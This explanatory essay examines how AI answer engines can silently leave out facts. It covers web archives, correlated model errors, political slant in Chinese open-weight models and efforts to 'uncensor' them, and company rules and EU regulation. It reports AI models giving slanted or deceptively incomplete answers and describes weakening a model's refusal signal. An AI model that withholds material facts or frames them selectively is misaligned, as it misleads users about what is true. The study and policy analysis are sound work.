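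An archive that copies a million pages a day can publish one hash that covers them all, instead of signing each page separately. It hashes each page, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Proving that a particular page belongs to the collection takes only about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the archive later changes or removes a page, the collection will no longer produce the published hash.

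None of this proves that the copy was accurate in the first place. An operator could insert a name into a page before calculating its hash, and every later check would succeed. The best protection is a second copy that another organisation made from the live page. If archives in three countries each copied the live page on Tuesday and all recorded three deaths, a forger would have had to corrupt all three archives to fake that number. If two of the archives had imported the first one's file instead, their copies would guard against later changes but not against a false original.

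Unaltered copies of a page often have different hashes because the advertisements or the displayed time changed between visits, so someone comparing archives has to compare the text of the article.

### Why no hash can prove that a collection is complete

The published hash covers only what the archive put into its collection. If the crawler never visited the port newspaper, or an employee deleted the report before calculating the hashes, every test would still pass.

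Proving that an archive is complete would require an independent list of everything it should contain. Printed newspapers nearly provide one because their issues are numbered, so a librarian who has issues 211 and 213 knows to look for 212. The web as a whole has no such numbering. Some sites number their articles or list their pages, which can reveal a gap, but the publisher controls the list and can remove an entry along with the article.

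### Someone has to know to look

An archive can preserve evidence of an omission that nobody discovers. People usually search the Wayback Machine by web address, so a reader needs to know which page to look up and roughly which date. Someone abroad who asks an AI about a port strike and gets a fluent but incomplete answer has probably never heard of the local newspaper whose archived coverage would show what was left out.

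Suppose 10,000 people read that answer, 100 of them suspect that something is missing, and ten of those check an archived copy of the newspaper's report. All ten depend on the same weekly crawl, so there is a 29% chance that they all learn of the deaths and a 71% chance that none of them do. Sending more people to the archive wouldn't improve those odds, but adding a second archive with its own crawler would.

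An archived page may matter even if only ten people read it, as long as one is a journalist. According to the Internet Archive's FAQ, more than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on the Wayback Machine. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few surviving newspapers, wrote in a petition that the work would be "incredibly difficult" without archived stories from defunct local outlets. People like Mendelson, who already have a subject and a reason to investigate it, can use an archive to prove what they suspect.

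With software, finding a deletion depends less on luck, because the software can compare successive copies of a page and flag deleted paragraphs. Somebody still has to choose which pages to watch, as the Hoover curator did with Girkin's. Otherwise the software would flag millions of harmless edits, more than anyone would have time to read.

Archives make the record of an event much harder to destroy, but they do little to stop people from overlooking it. They would help more against silent omission if answer engines used them.

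### Do answer engines retrieve archived pages?

Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots draw on archived copies. *The Baltimore Banner* said it blocked the Internet Archive because chatbots might "improperly cite" its work, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). That suggests the newspaper thinks chatbots could use archived copies, but it isn't evidence that they do.

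Answer engines probably seldom use archived pages. Most rely on search indexes built around live pages. The Archive designs the Wayback Machine for human readers and slows down automated visitors, and Graham told Deck and Tameez that its terms allow only scholarship and research. A commercial answer engine that fetched archived pages in bulk would probably break those terms.

Old pages can also reach a model through its pretraining text. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives, said in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* that companies such as OpenAI use both the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes huge collections of web pages. A model might therefore have learned from the newspaper's original report, although a live search would return the edited version.

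Researchers could test whether answer engines use web archives by choosing news articles whose publishers removed an important fact that survives in an archived copy. They would ask several engines a general question about each event, then ask again with an instruction to check the Wayback Machine. If the missing facts appeared only the second time, that would mean the engines can use archives but don't do so by default.

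An engine that used archives by default and preferred the oldest copy would bring back errors that newspapers had properly corrected. Early reports of a shooting, for example, often get the number of deaths wrong. It would be better to report both the original and corrected versions with their dates, but doing that for a billion users would require the kind of large-scale automated access that publishers want the Archive to prevent.

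## Can competition, open models or rules prevent silent omission?

An archived copy of the port newspaper's report helps only readers who think to look for it. Three other safeguards might alert other readers to the deaths. A rival answer engine could mention them, an older model on somebody's own computer might still contain information about them, or a law or company promise could prevent the omission.

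### Would a rival report what one company leaves out?

If the interior ministry persuades one AI company to leave the shooting out of its answers, competitors can gain by reporting it. A user who asks two chatbots may notice the difference, and if a journalist writes about it, the first company may lose its users' trust. The ministry would also find it harder to persuade a company based in another country.

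OpenAI uses similar reasoning about businesses that build products on its models. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its rules for models, gave those businesses broad freedom to restrict what a model discusses. OpenAI expected that any with "overly restrictive rules" would be "less competitive in an open market" (OpenAI, 2025). This argument is more convincing for refusals than for silent omissions, because customers can't leave over a restriction they haven't noticed.

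Competing models can differ a great deal, even under the same government. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes a test of four Chinese models in April. The researcher asked each model the same 40 questions about 36 countries, such as how they treat ethnic minorities. Claude then checked each answer for material about China that displaced material about the country in question. The table gives the share of such answers on the ten most affected topics.

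| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Choosing between competitors helps least when they all face the same legal pressure. Someone who asked Kimi in Mandarin about another country's opposition parties would have good reason to try Qwen as well. But when the researcher asked in English about each country's policy on Taiwan, all four models did badly, and Qwen was the worst, at 86%. In Mandarin, the average was 95%.

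These figures are approximate because the researcher asked each question only once in each language. The requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. Silent omissions are also much harder to notice than an answer about Estonia that turns into a statement about Chinese diplomacy.

Even when rival services give different answers, people have to ask more than one to discover an omission. Suppose 1,000 people ask an answer engine about the port strike, 5% of them also try another service, and that service mentions the deaths half the time. Only 25 people would learn about the deaths this way. That may be enough to prompt a complaint or a news story, but the other 975 would still have an incomplete account unless the story reached them.

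### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Asking a second model also helps less if it often fails in the same way as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

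| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

One would expect the Helm result if two models shared a misconception 40% of the time and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6). Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made the same mistakes more often. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when different companies had built them. Users who compare only the best models may therefore get less independent answers than they expect.

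Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some overlap was reasonable, because the employers all used the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuitable. Still, a fact that every answer engine ranks as minor is much like an applicant whom every employer rejects.

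None of this measures omissions directly. Leaving a fact out of a summary isn't the same as choosing a wrong answer from a list, and newer models may overlap more or less than these did. But retrieval gives answer engines another way to fail together. Suppose each engine omits the deaths at the port 50% of the time, including 40% of the time for a reason they all share, such as the news agency's refusal to let AI companies use its reports. Asking more engines could then never reduce the risk of missing the deaths below 40%.

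### What can an old downloaded model preserve?

An AI company can change ChatGPT or Claude overnight, but nobody can remotely change an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded. Someone who downloads one this month could ask it about the port strike in ten years, whatever the ministry has persuaded its developer to do since. If the developer published a hash of the file, the owner could also prove that the copy hadn't changed. Because each model's pretraining text stops at a certain date, a collection of old models preserves a rough series of snapshots of the web.

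Open models are poor archives, though. A model can't show which page it learned something from, and it may invent a death toll or produce nothing about a strike that got little coverage. It also can't cover later events unless the user connects it to a search engine, which brings back the problems of retrieval. If an old model's answer mentions three deaths, a reporter can treat that as a lead but still has to confirm it from another source.

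Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware. The full version of DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Compressed models can run on a single graphics card, but compression can change which topics a model's answers cover, as Perplexity found with its version of R1.

Several of the strongest open-weight model families come from Chinese developers, and the developers' restrictions can remain in the downloaded files. China Media Project tested "uncensored" copies of DeepSeek's R1 and found that they guided readers towards official views in the same ways as the company's own app. Newer releases may not answer more freely either. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's earlier chat model passed five of ten Chinese-language questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, while R1 passed none.

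Restrictions can also spread to models that other companies build. In early 2025, China Media Project (2025) tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian company had trained using R1. Its answer about Taiwan recommended an open mind and then described Taiwan as an integral part of China. Nvidia, the American chip company, was offering R1 to businesses at the time, and the researchers found no sign that it had retrained the model. Nvidia's product information made customers responsible for adapting the model.

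### Perplexity's attempt to uncensor DeepSeek

The best-known attempt to remove such restrictions is R1 1776, which Perplexity released in February 2025. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 topics that China censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and used these to train R1 further.

In its description of *R1 1776*, a model it had retrained to remove restrictions, Perplexity promised "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company had tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using people and other models to judge whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. The retrained model did about as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning, so removing the restrictions didn't seem to have made it less capable.

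A few weeks later, the China Media Project tried the free version on Perplexity's service and found its answers more nuanced than before in English but little changed in Chinese. Asked in Chinese about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the model praised the Chinese government and blamed foreign forces for false accusations.

Compression may explain part of this result, because the live service was still running the compressed copy whose refusals *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* describes. But the China Media Project mostly found slanted answers, which that paper didn't measure. Perplexity may have reduced refusals more successfully than slant.

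### Removing refusals without removing the slant

Volunteers also make "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, often by weakening the internal signal associated with refusing. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), an academic and member of Taiwan's parliament, tested whether this also removes political slant. The study compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with uncensored versions of each.

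The models judged pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan. Ko calculated a score for each pair from the probability that the model would agree with each statement:

score = P(yes to the statement on Taiwan's side) − P(yes to the statement on Beijing's side)

Scores could range from −1, for a model that always sided with Beijing, to +1, for one that always sided with Taiwan. Ko asked in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Software can convert between the two scripts without changing the words.

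Nvidia's original model averaged +0.57 in English and +0.58 in Traditional characters, but only +0.05 in Simplified characters. It gave a 0.06 probability that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the sentence was in Traditional characters, and 0.91 when the same sentence was in Simplified. The uncensored version's scores differed from the original's by at most 0.06. An American company can therefore release a model with this slant, and someone who downloads an uncensored copy will still get the slant.

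The edit had more effect on Qwen. It removed every refusal about the 1989 massacre and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34, but the edited model still agreed in all three scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

Ko found that a four-sentence system prompt worked much better, raising the uncensored Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. People who run their own copies can therefore correct a slant they know about without retraining the model. But anyone who hosts a model for others could presumably write a prompt that pushes its answers the other way.

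### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec treats "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as a form of lying. One of its examples is a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation, as well as a fluent answer that covers the square's monuments and the founding of the People's Republic but never mentions the massacre.

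OpenAI's rules have several exceptions. Users or businesses can override the rule against misleading people with explicit instructions, although OpenAI promises stronger protection in ChatGPT itself. The rule against avoiding sensitive topics has the lowest level of authority, so it is even easier to override. OpenAI also allows changes for "legal compliance". It promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, but doesn't promise a notice beside each affected answer. If a court in the port's country ordered OpenAI to leave out the deaths, it could comply and disclose the change somewhere few readers would look.

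OpenAI updated the document again in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The main changes it listed concerned teenagers, false premises in questions and the models' own limits, rather than omission.

Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should share relevant information by default, give balanced information on contested political questions, and avoid creating false impressions through selective framing. An operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh the default of sharing, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. If Claude followed this rule, an operator's ban on discussing the shooting would lead to a refusal instead of a silent omission.

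### Who checks whether the models comply?

Mostly, the companies themselves check whether their models follow the rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models didn't yet fully follow its rules, and it published a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the rules as possible. It also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. Anthropic reported a score of 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation, according to Fortune (2026).

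Outsiders can use published tests to check a company's results. But a model could pass a test question about Tiananmen and still omit the port shooting, because no short list of examples can cover every event. A high score for even-handedness doesn't guarantee completeness either.

OpenAI also says the Spec describes how the model should behave, not the whole product. If a search index excluded the local newspaper, the model could follow every rule and still give an incomplete answer. The promise about system messages might not apply, because nobody would have changed one.

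Publishing system prompts has a similar weakness. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has promised to do the same for Grok, but the prompt is only one of the six points where a company can remove an event. Readers also have to trust that the published version is complete and current.

### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

European law will soon require some outside checks. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so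 there are no results yet.

*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that those duties will require OpenAI to assess the risks its service creates, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. One of the risks the law names is harm to media pluralism, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think this should include how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

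Approved researchers will also be able to request internal data for studies of these risks. Records of the pages that ChatGPT fetched but didn't use could help them find omissions that are invisible in the finished answers, but it isn't clear whether they can request those records. They would still need some reason to look at the port strike among millions of other subjects.

The law's coverage of ChatGPT is uncertain too. The Commission based its decision on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't use web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to examine an answer about the port that drew on web pages but not one that relied only on the model's training.

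A separate European law, the AI Act, requires developers to publish information about their training data, as Sadeddine and colleagues note. A general description of the data might show that a model learned mostly from state media, but it wouldn't show that one newspaper's report was missing.

Neither law requires every answer to be complete. Under the Digital Services Act, companies must also reduce risks to elections and public security and limit the spread of illegal content. A cautious company could try to meet those duties by leaving more out of its answers.

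### When neutrality rules become censorship

A government could go further and require AI answers to be neutral. The main objection is that somebody would have to define neutrality, and the government might define it in its own favour.

Ko's study shows how hard it is to judge AI answers for bias fairly, even for a researcher who wants to expose it. Ko examined the scoring rules of several related benchmarks about Taiwan, including an earlier one of Ko's own. The rules treated some of the Taiwanese state's official terms as warning signs and counted a refusal to take sides as soft censorship. When Ko applied them to the new answers, the models closest to Taiwan's official position failed mostly because they mentioned Beijing's claim, even though they attributed it to Beijing or denied it.

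Every model also scored 0.10 to 0.33 higher when the questions called the country "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" and gave the People's Republic its full name. With the original wording, the Simplified Chinese answers from Nvidia's model didn't clearly favour either side, but with the new wording they favoured Taiwan's. Ko proposes Taiwan's constitution as the standard for factual questions. Beijing would reject that, so a regulator who enforced such a test would be taking a side.

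In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance that December on writing these principles into contracts. The order covers only what the government buys and doesn't regulate the answers that companies give the public.

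The order's main example of ideological bias is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include suppressing facts about race or sex. That part of the definition could help against some omissions. But the definition also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a company that wanted to keep its government contracts might mention research on discrimination less often. It might do the same in its public products to avoid maintaining two versions. It is unclear whether any company has done this.

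A government can use mandatory tests to enforce omissions as easily as to detect them. In China, according to CEIAS, developers must submit a 2,000-question test set before releasing a service, and the model must respond acceptably at least 90% of the time.

### Requiring disclosure instead

Governments could require AI companies to disclose what they filter, which would avoid the need to judge answers. For example, a law could make them publish their system prompts, the websites they exclude from retrieval, and the number of government requests they receive. Google has for years published figures on government requests to remove content. Asare-Kyei, of the Oversight Board, has called for an end to the secrecy around government influence on chatbots.

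Suppose an AI company had to report that the ministry had asked it to restrict answers about the port and that it had agreed. Even if the company's report didn't mention the deaths, reporters and auditors would know which subject to investigate.

A dishonest company could leave the request out of its report, so somebody would need the power to check. An independent auditor with access to the company's blocklists and instructions could compare them with the report. Audits under the Digital Services Act might eventually do this for ChatGPT.

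Disclosure would work less well against informal pressure. A minister might phone an executive instead of sending a formal request, or the company might drop the subject because it expected a complaint. In either case the company would have no formal request to report, although a blocked newspaper should still appear on the list of excluded websites. If the newspaper's report was missing only because a crawler failed to copy it, the company could publish complete and honest lists without knowing that its answers left anything out.
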